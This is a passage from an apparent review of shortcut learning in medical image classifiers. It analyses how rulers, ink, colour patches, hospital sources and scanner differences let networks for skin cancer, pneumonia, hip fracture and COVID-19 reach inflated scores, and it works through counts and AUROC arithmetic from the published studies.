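Rieger and colleagues nevertheless concluded from saliency heat maps that their networks had learned to use rulers. Their training method may explain why such a weak cue was worth learning. Because cancers were scarce, the researchers weighted the loss so that the two classes counted equally, which made each malignant image count about 8.5 times as much as a benign one. Malignant images are 23% of the ruler images but carry 72% of their total weight in the loss.

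Heat maps do not show how much a ruler changes a prediction. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, came across more direct evidence while testing software that paints artificial skin over part of an image. In a few cases the software covered ruler markings, and the predicted probability of cancer dropped sharply.

Networks thus still used rulers to some extent despite the archive's roughly 2,950 counterexamples, but there were enough counterexamples to reveal this. A random fifth of the images would include about 190 benign lesions with rulers, and a developer could compare the false-alarm rate on these with the rate on other benign lesions.

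*Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) makes a better count possible because it labelled rulers by hand in 35,574 images from the 2017 and 2020 ISIC competitions. It labelled surgical ink by colour, then checked the labels manually. However, the study demonstrated ruler bias with an artificially skewed training set, so the result does not show how much a model trained on the original images would rely on rulers. Physician's Weekly summarises a test of scale bars on a marketed melanoma classifier, but outsiders cannot count the rulers in that product's training data.

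### Seven artefacts in 3,466 images

The most systematic hand count is by Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020). In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, they labelled 2,594 ISIC images for seven artefacts: dark corners (produced by the dermatoscope), hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. They also labelled 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many difficult cases.

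The correlations between these artefacts and malignancy were modest. The paper plots the number of benign and malignant images with each artefact as circles of different sizes and gives no percentages, so exact frequencies for rulers and ink would have to be counted from the labels, which Bissoto and colleagues made public. The weak correlations suggest that a shortcut based on dark corners, hair or gel alone would often be wrong, and that counterexamples are common.

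Bissoto and colleagues trained networks to detect the artefacts and got an AUROC of 0.98 each for rulers, ink and patches. With 90% of each image covered, the AUROC was still 0.88 for rulers, 0.81 for ink and 0.98 for patches. Most of these cues are therefore easy to detect but predict the diagnosis poorly.

Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a model might combine several weak cues into a strong one, but they think it more likely that models exploit subtle differences in equipment or procedure, which people may be unable to see. If they are right, a hand count would miss the most important cues.

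### Models that never saw the lesion

The group's earlier paper, *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), had given it reason to suspect strong cues outside the lesion. The paper trained and tested networks on ISIC images in which a black box hid the lesion. Even with at least 70% of each image covered, the AUROC was 0.711, above a benchmark score for dermatologists. The comparison is not quite fair to the dermatologists, who judged a separate set of 100 images by questionnaire and in a clinic would also know the patient's age and whether the lesion was growing, itching or bleeding.

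In the 2020 paper, Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the corresponding part of an average training image. The AUROCs on ISIC were:

| What the images showed | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything** | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| **Only the skin around the lesion** | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| **A black box over the lesion** | 0.771 | 0.670 |
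| **A black box over at least 70% of the image** | 0.711 | 0.598 |

Replacing the background lowered the score by 0.113 when most of the image was hidden, but by only 0.048 when the lesion was visible. When the lesion is hidden, a network will use whatever remains, so the hidden-lesion scores measure how much information the background contains, not how much of it an ordinary model uses.

Some of that information may also be legitimate. The skin around a lesion shows its outline, and a box covering the lesion shows its approximate size. Bissoto and colleagues found that size and position became much more important to the networks once boxes hid the lesions. Size is a sign of melanoma, although the photographs are not all at the same scale.

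Patches and gel borders cannot explain the whole result either. A network trained on ISIC images with the largest boxes scored 0.715 on Atlas images with the same boxes, and the Atlas contains no patches or gel borders.

### Reversing the correlations

Bissoto and colleagues also built "trap sets". They amplified the correlations between the artefacts and malignancy in the training images and reversed them in the test images, so a model that had learned the artefacts would do badly. Selecting such sets from real images requires the collection to contain conflicting examples for at least some artefacts.

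They used the trap sets to test a debiasing method called Learning Not to Learn. One part of the network extracts features from the image, and a classifier predicts malignancy from them. Seven other classifiers learn to detect the seven artefacts from the same features. As these classifiers improve, the training procedure sends their corrections back to the feature extractor with the sign reversed, which pushes it to discard the information they use.

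| Network (ResNet18, a standard design) | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| **Average background** | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| **Learning Not to Learn** | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

The ordinary network scored below 0.5 on the trap test, so it followed the artefacts even when they pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Debiasing raised its score only to about chance. Replacing the background raised the score more, but slightly lowered the score on the Atlas.

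Bissoto and colleagues emphasise a larger gain from debiasing on the Atlas's ordinary photographs, from 0.634 to 0.701, but those two scores come from different network designs. With the same design, the gain was 0.024, about the size of the variation between runs. They also tried the method on 25,331 ISIC images with machine-made artefact labels, and it brought no improvement.

The trap sets show that networks can learn these cues and that removing them afterwards is hard. Because the training correlations were artificially strong, a score of 0.447 is weak evidence of how much a model trained on the unaltered archive would rely on the same artefacts.

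### Ink is common on harmless lesions too

Doctors draw on the skin to mark where they will take a biopsy, so ink also reflects suspicion. *Global Saliency* (2019) reports how often it appears in 12,563 clinical images, using software to find the inked pixels:

| Diagnosis | Images with ink |
|---|---|
| **Melanoma** | 58% |
| **Basal cell carcinoma** | 74% |
| **Squamous cell carcinoma** | 68% |
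| **Actinic keratosis (precancerous)** | 76% |
| **Seborrheic keratosis (benign)** | 58% |
| **Nevus, or mole (benign)** | 48% |
| **Other** | 66% |

Ink appears equally often in images of melanomas and of harmless seborrheic keratoses. Ink alone would distinguish melanomas from moles with an AUROC of only 0.55. Counterexamples are nearly as common as aligned examples, because 42% of the melanoma images have no ink and 48% of the mole images have some. The study assembled a second training set in which exactly 66% of the images in every class had ink.

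This collection probably understates the problem in other collections. All its diagnoses came from tissue samples, so doctors had thought every lesion worth a biopsy. In ISIC, some diagnoses come from expert consensus. If doctors never marked those lesions for biopsy, ink would separate benign from malignant images more sharply than it does here. Researchers could check this in the 2017 and 2020 competition images using the ink labels from *Skin Deep Unlearning*.

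### Coloured patches never appear beside a cancer

The coloured patches in ISIC are a one-sided case. They are bright ellipses near the edge of the image, which Rieger and colleagues describe as band-aids and Nauta and colleagues as colour calibration charts. Rieger and colleagues report them in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), which used the same dataset, gives a figure of 9,209 out of 19,370 benign images, or 48%. Nauta and colleagues downloaded the images again and obtained slightly different totals:

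| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch** | 0 | 8,973 |
| **No patch** | 2,506 | 10,325 |

These counts are partly automatic. Rieger and colleagues located the patches with software that searched for regions whose colour differed from that of typical Caucasian skin, and Nauta and colleagues reused the results. However, they also checked altered versions of all 492 malignant test images by eye for another purpose, and would probably have noticed if any of the originals had a patch.

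Neither paper names the project that supplied the patched images. The most likely source is the Study of Nevi in Children, which photographed children's moles. Melanoma is very rare in children, so a collection like that could easily contain thousands of benign lesions and no cancers. More images from the same project would not supply the missing examples of cancers with patches.

Like the fractures without a cast in the wrist example, the 10,325 benign images without a patch force a model to learn something about the lesions. But nothing in training penalises the model for calling a cancer benign when there is a patch beside it. A classifier that only detected patches would have an AUROC of 0.73, much higher than one that only detected rulers.

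Held-out images from the same archive cannot reveal the dangerous error either, which is missing a cancer that has a patch beside it, because no image shows both. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) therefore reports accuracy for only three groups: cancers, benign lesions with a patch, and benign lesions without one. A developer could notice that false alarms occur almost entirely on benign lesions without patches, but would have to guess how the model classifies a cancer with a patch.

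### Pasting patches onto cancers

None of the malignant images contained patches, so Nauta and colleagues created some that did. They trained VGG16, a standard network, on 80% of the images. Then they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them onto the malignant test images, keeping the 361 in which the patch did not overlap the lesion. They also painted artificial skin over the patches in benign images. Finally, they trained a second network on data in which they had painted over every patch.

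| Correctly classified | Original training data | Patches painted over in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Malignant, no patch** | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| **Malignant, patch pasted on** | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| **Benign, with its patch** | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| **Benign, patch painted over** | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| **Benign, never had a patch** | 53.7% | 58.6% |

When Nauta and colleagues placed a patch beside the cancers, the first network missed most of those it had previously detected. This happened in 69.5% of all 361 images, or about 78% of those it had originally classified correctly. To check whether the patches were just hiding useful skin, they painted artificial skin over the same spots instead, and this did not cause the large drops in correct classifications.

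The model still classified 78.8% of the benign images with patches as benign after the patches were removed, compared with 53.7% of the benign images that never had one. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may occur more often with lesions that are clearly benign, which would fit a collection of children's moles. The model in *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* depended more heavily on patches, and classified benign images no better than chance once the patches were removed.

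Rieger and colleagues' results also suggest that the patched lesions are easy to classify. Their ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.93 on all test images and 0.87 on those without patches, and a network that had never trained on a patched image scored almost the same, 0.93 and 0.88. A higher score on the full test set therefore does not show that a model has learned the shortcut.

### Repairs without the missing images

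Rieger and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by adding a term to the loss that penalises a network for giving importance to the patch. This raised the AUROC on images without patches from 0.87 to 0.89, only slightly more than leaving the patched images out of training did. They did not test either network on cancers with patches, so these scores cannot show whether the penalty stopped the network from classifying such cancers as benign, which is the dangerous error.

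Nauta and colleagues ran that test on their second network, and pasted patches still cut its detection rate from 83.9% to 51.2%. They suspect the patches were too unlike anything in its training data. Painting over every patch had removed the misleading association, but it also left the network with no examples of patches, and so no evidence that they are irrelevant.

The repair may also have created a new cue. Painted-over areas appeared only in benign training images, just as patches had. Nauta and colleagues saw little evidence that the second network used them. However, when they painted over random areas in images without patches, the second network's detection rate fell from 86.8% to 79.3%, while the first network's fell from 90.2% to 87.0%. Some of these areas covered part of the lesion, which would affect both networks, but a weak new shortcut would explain the larger fall in the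 second. Pasting patches onto malignant training images would avoid this problem by supplying the missing counterexamples.

Recent work still finds that classifiers use these cues. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) matched features inside a melanoma model with concepts such as "ruler" and "band-aid", and measured how much they contributed to its predictions. Blue band-aids and red skin counted strongly towards "other", while scale bars counted slightly more towards "melanoma". This fits the ISIC counts, in which patches are a strong one-sided cue and rulers are a weak one with many counterexamples. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) checks audits of this kind using artificially altered images and matched positive controls.

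*CAMEO* (2026) names rulers, dark corners and the tone of the surrounding skin as three misleading cues that recur in dermoscopy collections. It addresses them by editing the skin around the lesion and leaving the lesion untouched, which limits what it can do about artefacts lying across the lesion. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) describes such artefacts as especially hard to remove. Bissoto and colleagues found the same problem with hair, gel bubbles and even rulers.

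## Hospital and scanner records in pneumonia and fracture X-rays

An archive normally records which hospital each image came from, whereas rulers and chest drains have to be found by looking at the images. Hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are, so a network that recognises the hospital can adjust its estimate of disease without using anything in the lungs. All the models in this section are research models.

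The best-known case concerns pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reproduced CheXNet and trained it on X-rays from two sources. One was ChestX-ray14, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, and the other was a set of 42,396 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 images from a network of Indiana hospitals for testing. Pneumonia labels were on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The two training sources give this table:

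| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| **Mount Sinai** | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| **NIH** | 1,353 | 110,767 |

A rule that labels every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia and every NIH image as not pneumonia is right on 125,282 images and wrong on 29,234. About 70% of the patients were in the training set, so the network trained on about 20,000 images that contradict the rule, including roughly 950 NIH images labeled as pneumonia.

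Software assigned the labels by reading radiologists' reports. On 122 Mount Sinai reports that people had also labelled, it found 34 of the 41 pneumonia cases and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81 reports. Errors at that rate would move a few thousand images between the columns, but both conflicting cells would still hold many images. The bigger problem is that the hospitals used different definitions of pneumonia. The Mount Sinai software counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than NIH used. Part of the correlation between hospital and label therefore comes from the labelling. Part also comes from the patients, since most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of people too unstable to go to the radiology department.

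### Why 29,234 counterexamples did not prevent the shortcut

The hospital alone is a poor yes-or-no test for pneumonia. Labeling every Mount Sinai image positive and every NIH image negative is correct for 81% of the images, compared with 90% for labeling every image negative.

But a network outputs a probability, and the probability of pneumonia differs greatly between hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. Predicting the overall pneumonia rate of 10.3% for every image produces an average loss of 0.33. Predicting 34.2% for Mount Sinai images and 1.2% for NIH images lowers it to 0.22, without using any information about the lungs.

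The best prediction also differs between hospitals for patients whose lungs look the same. The odds of pneumonia are about 0.52 to 1 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 to 1 at NIH, a 43-fold difference. If a shadow on the lung tripled the odds, the best prediction would be a 61% chance of pneumonia for a Mount Sinai patient and 3.5% for an NIH patient.

This adjustment already accounts for the 27,881 Mount Sinai images without pneumonia, which are why the starting probability is 34% and not 100%. Counterexamples like these keep a network from treating the hospital as proof of disease, but the hospital still helps predict the disease as long as it is more common at one hospital than at the other.

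### How a network can tell the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. Heat maps showed that it relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left and right. These tokens differ between hospitals.

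Covering the tokens would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of those regions were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence. The heat maps explain only the network that identified hospitals, so they do not show that the pneumonia network used the tokens.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that networks can identify an X-ray's source from a tiny piece of the image. They trained networks to distinguish four public archives: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. Accuracy was 99.4% with a central square of 128 by 128 pixels and 73% with 8 by 8 pixels, while guessing would give 25%. Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded the source, including for archives they had never trained on.

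The same can happen inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test scans came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners, and the hospital had stored the Fujifilm images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

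Pneumonia was more common in the ward scans (41.1%) than in the emergency scans (32.8%), but the department is a very weak cue because only 7% of these scans came from the emergency department. If the percentages refer to images, a rule based only on the department would have an AUROC of about 0.51.

Whether the scan was portable is more informative. Based on the same figures, about 40% of the portable scans with a recorded department showed pneumonia, compared with about 17% of all other Mount Sinai images, so this cue alone would give an AUROC of around 0.60. Zech and colleagues suggest that a network could learn the cue, but they did not test this. They point out that a model relying on it might work equally well at other hospitals, where portable scanners are also used for the sickest patients, and still be of little clinical use.

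### A pooled score higher than either hospital's

The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined score can exceed both because an AUROC compares every positive with every negative, including negatives from the other hospital.

Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, express this as a sum:

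AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × AUROCᵢⱼ

Here AUROCᵢⱼ compares the positives from group *i* with the negatives from group *j*, and wᵢⱼ is the share of all positive-negative pairs that are of this kind. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the same formula for two groups. The full NIH and Mount Sinai counts produce these shares:

| Image with pneumonia | Image without | Share of pairs | Rule that knows only the hospital |
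|---|---|---|---|
| **Mount Sinai** | NIH | 73.1% | always right |
| **Mount Sinai** | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | tie |
| **NIH** | NIH | 6.8% | tie |
| **NIH** | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | always wrong |

If ties count as half, the hospital-only rule has an AUROC of 0.731 + 0.126, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images, after outside reviewers had seen their first analysis. The rule ignores the X-ray, but it scored higher than the trained network did within either hospital.

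The formula also shows where the network's 0.931 came from. Pairs within one hospital contribute only about 0.20 to the total, so the network must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. The same calculation for networks trained at a single hospital gives a useful comparison:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Cross-hospital pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
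| **NIH** | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.79 |
| **Mount Sinai** | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.89 |
| **Both** | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.98 |

The networks trained at one hospital also score higher on the pooled data than on either hospital's data alone, although they could not have learned that pneumonia rates differ between the two. Perhaps the NIH patients without pneumonia were healthier than those at Mount Sinai and therefore easier to tell from pneumonia patients. A high pooled score therefore suggests a shortcut but does not prove one. Adding the second hospital to the training data provides stronger evidence, because it raised the cross-hospital score to 0.98 but hardly changed performance within Mount Sinai (0.802 to 0.805) or within NIH (0.750 to 0.733).

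Anyone with the predictions and the hospital names could have made this comparison before testing the network elsewhere. Statisticians had described the problem years earlier. In *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) simulated a diagnostic marker that was equally accurate at two centres but tended to give higher values at one of them. Pooling the data made the marker look more accurate than it was when that centre also had a larger share of the cases, and less accurate when the shares were equal.

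Their remedy is to compare each case only with controls from the same centre, which lowers the AUROC of Zech and colleagues' network from 0.93 to about 0.80.

The conflict-set AUROC, which compares NIH images showing pneumonia with Mount Sinai images showing none, would be an even more direct measure. The test set should have contained about 270 such NIH images and 5,500 such Mount Sinai images. Zech and colleagues do not report this AUROC, and it cannot be calculated from the published scores because these pairs are too small a share of all pairs to affect the pooled AUROC much.

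### Results at a third hospital system

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.815 on the Indiana images. That is higher than its score within either training hospital, and higher than the scores of the NIH network (0.725) and the Mount Sinai network (0.756) on the same images. Most of the drop from 0.931 therefore seems to come from the inflated starting figure, though Zech and colleagues present it as a failure to generalise. The 95% confidence interval for the Indiana score is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia.

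The networks trained at a single hospital provide clearer evidence that performance drops at other hospitals. The NIH network scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, while the Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. Because each network had trained at only one hospital, a difference in pneumonia rates between the two cannot explain these losses, but differences in patients, labels or equipment could.

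To isolate the effect of the prevalence gap, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group overall, but its distribution between the hospitals varied. An earlier version of the paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), gives the full results:

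| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Pneumonias at the lower-rate hospital | Negatives at the higher-rate hospital | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **9.9% / 0.1%** | 10 | 9,010 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| **9% / 1%** | 100 | 9,100 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| **5% / 5%** | no lower rate | no higher rate | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| **1% / 9%** | 100 | 9,100 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| **0.1% / 9.9%** | 10 | 9,010 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

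The wider the gap, the better the network did on new images from the same two hospitals. In all four unbalanced groups it did significantly worse in Indiana, while in the balanced group the two scores were almost equal. Whether the imbalance harmed performance in Indiana is less certain, because the confidence intervals for the Indiana scores of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

The total number of conflicting examples can mislead when a disease is rare. Even in the most extreme groups, 9,020 of the 20,000 patients (45%) contradicted the shortcut, but nearly all of them were healthy patients at the hospital with more pneumonia. Only ten were pneumonia patients at the other hospital, and about seven of those would have been in the training set.

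### The same problem in other combinations of archives

Compton and colleagues tested how often adding training data from a second hospital does harm. They trained networks to predict nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, first on one of the four archives and then on that archive plus another. They tested each network on both sources and recorded its lowest accuracy across the four cells.

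Adding the second archive lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though that archive was one of the two test sources. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose on the aligned examples and fell on the conflicting ones, as it would if the network had begun to use the hospital to predict disease. Every combined training set had images with and without the disease from both archives. The smallest disease group, pneumothorax in PadChest, had about 310 images.

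Part of the harm may instead come from adding an archive with little disease. The median worst-cell accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16, which suggests that the networks rarely classified an image as positive. Adding such an archive could make positive classifications even rarer, and accuracy at a fixed cut-off would then fall even if the ranking of patients did not change.

The researchers also tried discarding healthy images from one archive until the disease rates matched. This improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases where the extra archive had hurt, but it beat training on a single archive in only 33. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the extra archive had helped, probably because it threw away useful data.

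Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate how well a network will perform at another hospital without using images from there. They shuffle the pixels of every X-ray, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the overall mix of light and dark, and train a second network on the shuffled images. On MIMIC-CXR, this second network reached an AUROC of 0.63. They treat the excess over 0.5 as evidence of shortcuts and subtract it from the ordinary network's 0.85. The resulting estimate of 0.73 matched the ordinary network's score on CheXpert.

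The method was less accurate in the other direction. It predicted that a network trained on CheXpert would score 0.72 on MIMIC-CXR, but the network scored 0.77, closer to its uncorrected score of 0.79. Shuffling also destroys metal tokens and written text, so the estimate cannot include shortcuts that depend on them.

### Hip fractures and matched patients

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, 3% of them with a fracture. The dataset also recorded each patient's age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, along with facts about how each image was made, including the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as urgent.

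A model could predict all of these from the X-ray better than chance. It identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, urgent orders with 0.79 and fractures with 0.78. A model that used only the hospital's records predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

The researchers then tested the fracture model on patients with similar circumstances. They kept all 207 test images with a fracture and selected about as many without one, matching them on more and more variables:

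| How the images without a fracture were chosen | AUROC |
|---|---|
| **At random** | 0.77 |
| **Matched on age and sex** | 0.76 |
| **Matched on all patient variables** | 0.67 |
| **Matched on patient and hospital variables** | 0.52 |

The model did no better than chance when images with and without fractures were matched on both patient traits and scanning circumstances. The 204 matched images without a fracture came from the original test set, so that set already held the counterexamples needed to expose the shortcut. Matching on age and sex alone would not have exposed it.

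The model had little chance of detecting fractures. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs. They reduced the output to ten numbers and fitted a simple classifier to these. The scanner was the largest source of variation between the images, so the ten numbers captured differences between scanners well, while a thin fracture line could easily disappear. The training set also had only 572 images with a fracture.

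A different hip-fracture model, by Gale and colleagues, kept its AUROC of 0.99 after matching. It appears to be the model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found to be weak on subtle fractures. It had trained on about twice as many images as the other model, 12% of them with fractures. It first located the hip joint, then examined that area at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Fewer variables were available for matching, so this was a weaker test, but it shows that a network trained on hospital X-rays need not depend on the circumstances of the scan.

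A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen might treat such a model's score as separate evidence, even though the score partly reflects the same fall. Badgeley and colleagues also simulated this mistake by combining the image model's score with the patient details as if the two were independent, and got an AUROC of 0.84. A model trained on the image and the details together, which could account for the overlap, reached 0.86.

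### MRI scans with no counterexamples

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately created the extreme case in *SpurBreast*. They used breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients, from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 or 3 tesla. The task was to identify which image slices contained a tumour. For training and validation, they took tumour slices only from the 1.5-tesla scanners and tumour-free slices only from the 3-tesla ones. The test set consisted of 150 other patients, randomly selected.

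The paper gives the number of patients and images in each split but does not break them down by label. By design, though, the training and validation sets contain no images in either cell where the cue conflicts with the label. Two standard networks reached 99% accuracy in validation but 52% and 55% on the test set. With vertical orientation as the cue, accuracy fell from 100% in validation to 52% on the test set. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results.

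A perfect correlation did not have this effect when the cue was ethnicity. With all the tumour slices from one group and all the tumour-free slices from another, test accuracy was 71% to 72%, compared with 77% to 79% for a small training set without the correlation. Ethnicity is presumably much harder to detect in a breast scan than field strength, so the networks learned more about tumours. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that which cue a network uses depends on how available the cue is, as well as how well it predicts the label.

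Every patient in the original collection used for *SpurBreast* had cancer, and a scan normally includes slices with and without the tumour, all from the same machine. The collection should therefore have plenty of images with and without tumours at both field strengths. The researchers had to discard slices to remove two of these four combinations, so *SpurBreast* is not evidence that networks trained on the original scans use the field strength.

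### Text in the corner of the X-ray

Hospital software often prints text onto an X-ray, such as a patient identifier or the hospital's name. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for parts of a network that respond to this text. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and components called attention heads determine how much information to take from each patch. In one such network, a single head concentrated on the top-left corner in 62% of 200 images from a COVID-19 collection and 79% of 200 NIH images.

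When the researchers replaced the corner with artificial tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in the affected images and did not change in the others. So the head responds to the contents of the corner. But the network had trained only on everyday photographs, so the head cannot have learned this response from a link between hospital text and disease. It may simply attend to high-contrast marks.

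Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that further training on X-rays preserves the model's reliance on text because the text correlates with the disease rates of different institutions. They give no counts of images with and without text for each diagnosis in either collection, so there is no way to fill in the four-cell table or check whether the text was informative.

Their tests also found no sign that the head matters for diagnosis. In a version of the network trained on CheXpert, switching the head off changed the predicted diagnosis in 4.9% of the images where it had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. The researchers conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result fits equally well with a network that doesn't use the text. Comparing the diagnoses before and after painting over the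 corner would help to decide between these explanations, and they had already made the altered images.

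## COVID-19 collections in which each source supplied one label

In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, both hospitals supplied images with and without the disease. But in many of the collections used in 2020 to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, positive images came from one set of sources and negative images from another, so a network could get nearly every answer right by recognising the source. The networks trained on these collections were research models, although one may have reached hospitals.

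Each source supplied one label because COVID-19 X-rays were scarce. The main public supply was a GitHub repository that Cohen and colleagues compiled from scientific papers, websites and doctors' uploads. In April 2020 it held 144 frontal X-rays. Older archives such as ChestX-ray14 had plenty of negatives but no positives, because they predated the disease. Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, found that the released datasets mainly combined positives from collections like Cohen's with negatives from older archives.

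*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes several early examples. Narin and colleagues combined 50 COVID-19 images from the GitHub repository with 50 healthy ones from an archive on the data-science site Kaggle, and reported 98% accuracy. The Kaggle archive contains only children's X-rays. COVID-Net, a network designed for this task, used 183 images of COVID-19, 5,538 of other pneumonia and 8,066 of healthy people, drawn from several sources, and reached 92% accuracy.

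### Which cells were empty

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built two collections to study the problem. Dataset I imitated the popular ones by joining the GitHub repository to ChestX-ray14. Dataset II was meant to be better matched. Its positives came from BIMCV-COVID-19+, a set from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, and its negatives from PadChest, an archive from one hospital in the same region. With Narin and colleagues' set added, the counts are:

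| Collection | COVID-19 source, positive | COVID-19 source, negative | Older archive, positive | Older archive, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narin and colleagues** | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| **Dataset I** | 312 | 96 | 0 | 112,120 |
| **Dataset II** | 1,596 | 0 | 0 | 96,270 |

Any conflicting examples would appear in the two middle columns. Dataset II has none, although it was supposed to be the better design. Taking both sources from one region may have made the images more alike, but it did not add any conflicting examples.

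Dataset I has counterexamples in only one direction, as did the data with coloured patches, which never appeared beside a cancer. DeGrave and colleagues describe the repository as their source of positives, but their data summary lists 96 of its 408 images as negative, most of them apparently showing other kinds of pneumonia. These 96 images contradict the rule "an image from the repository shows COVID-19", but no image in the dataset contradicts the rule "an image from ChestX-ray14 does not show COVID-19".

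Only 96 of the 112,528 images are counterexamples, so a network that has learned to identify the source can also reduce its error only slightly by learning anything else. A rule that uses only the source misclassifies fewer than one image in a thousand and has an AUROC above 0.999.

### Why a held-out test looked excellent

Images held out from the same collection lack the same counterexamples. In Dataset II, every held-out positive comes from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and every held-out negative from PadChest, so a perfect detector of either the source or the disease would score 1.0. Holding out more images or keeping each patient's X-rays in the same split would not distinguish the two detectors.

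Dataset I offered slightly more, since a random tenth of the repository would include about 31 positives and ten negatives. Comparing only these images with each other would remove the difference between sources, as in the same-centre comparison that Janes and colleagues recommend. But ten negatives give a very uncertain estimate, and they barely affect the ordinary score, which also includes more than 25,000 test images from ChestX-ray14.

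DeGrave and colleagues trained one DenseNet-121, a standard network used in several published COVID-19 models, on each dataset and tested both networks on both datasets. The network trained on Dataset I had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on Dataset II. The one trained on Dataset II had an AUROC of 0.995 on its own held-out images and 0.70 on Dataset I. Chance is 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second lost about 60%.

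The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a network trained on everyday photographs, generalised no better. The task might also have differed, because images published in papers probably show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. When they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, the external AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.74, which is within the variation between runs.

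That relabelling may also have changed the four-cell table. If the researchers kept the remaining Spanish images as negatives, BIMCV-COVID-19+ then supplied both labels, and its negatives fell in a conflicting cell that had been empty. The internal AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.973, which is consistent with the source no longer predicting the label in every case.

### What the networks used

A drop at other hospitals does not identify the cue, so DeGrave and colleagues looked for it in three ways. They began with saliency maps made by a method called Expected Gradients, which gives each pixel *i* of an image *x* the importance

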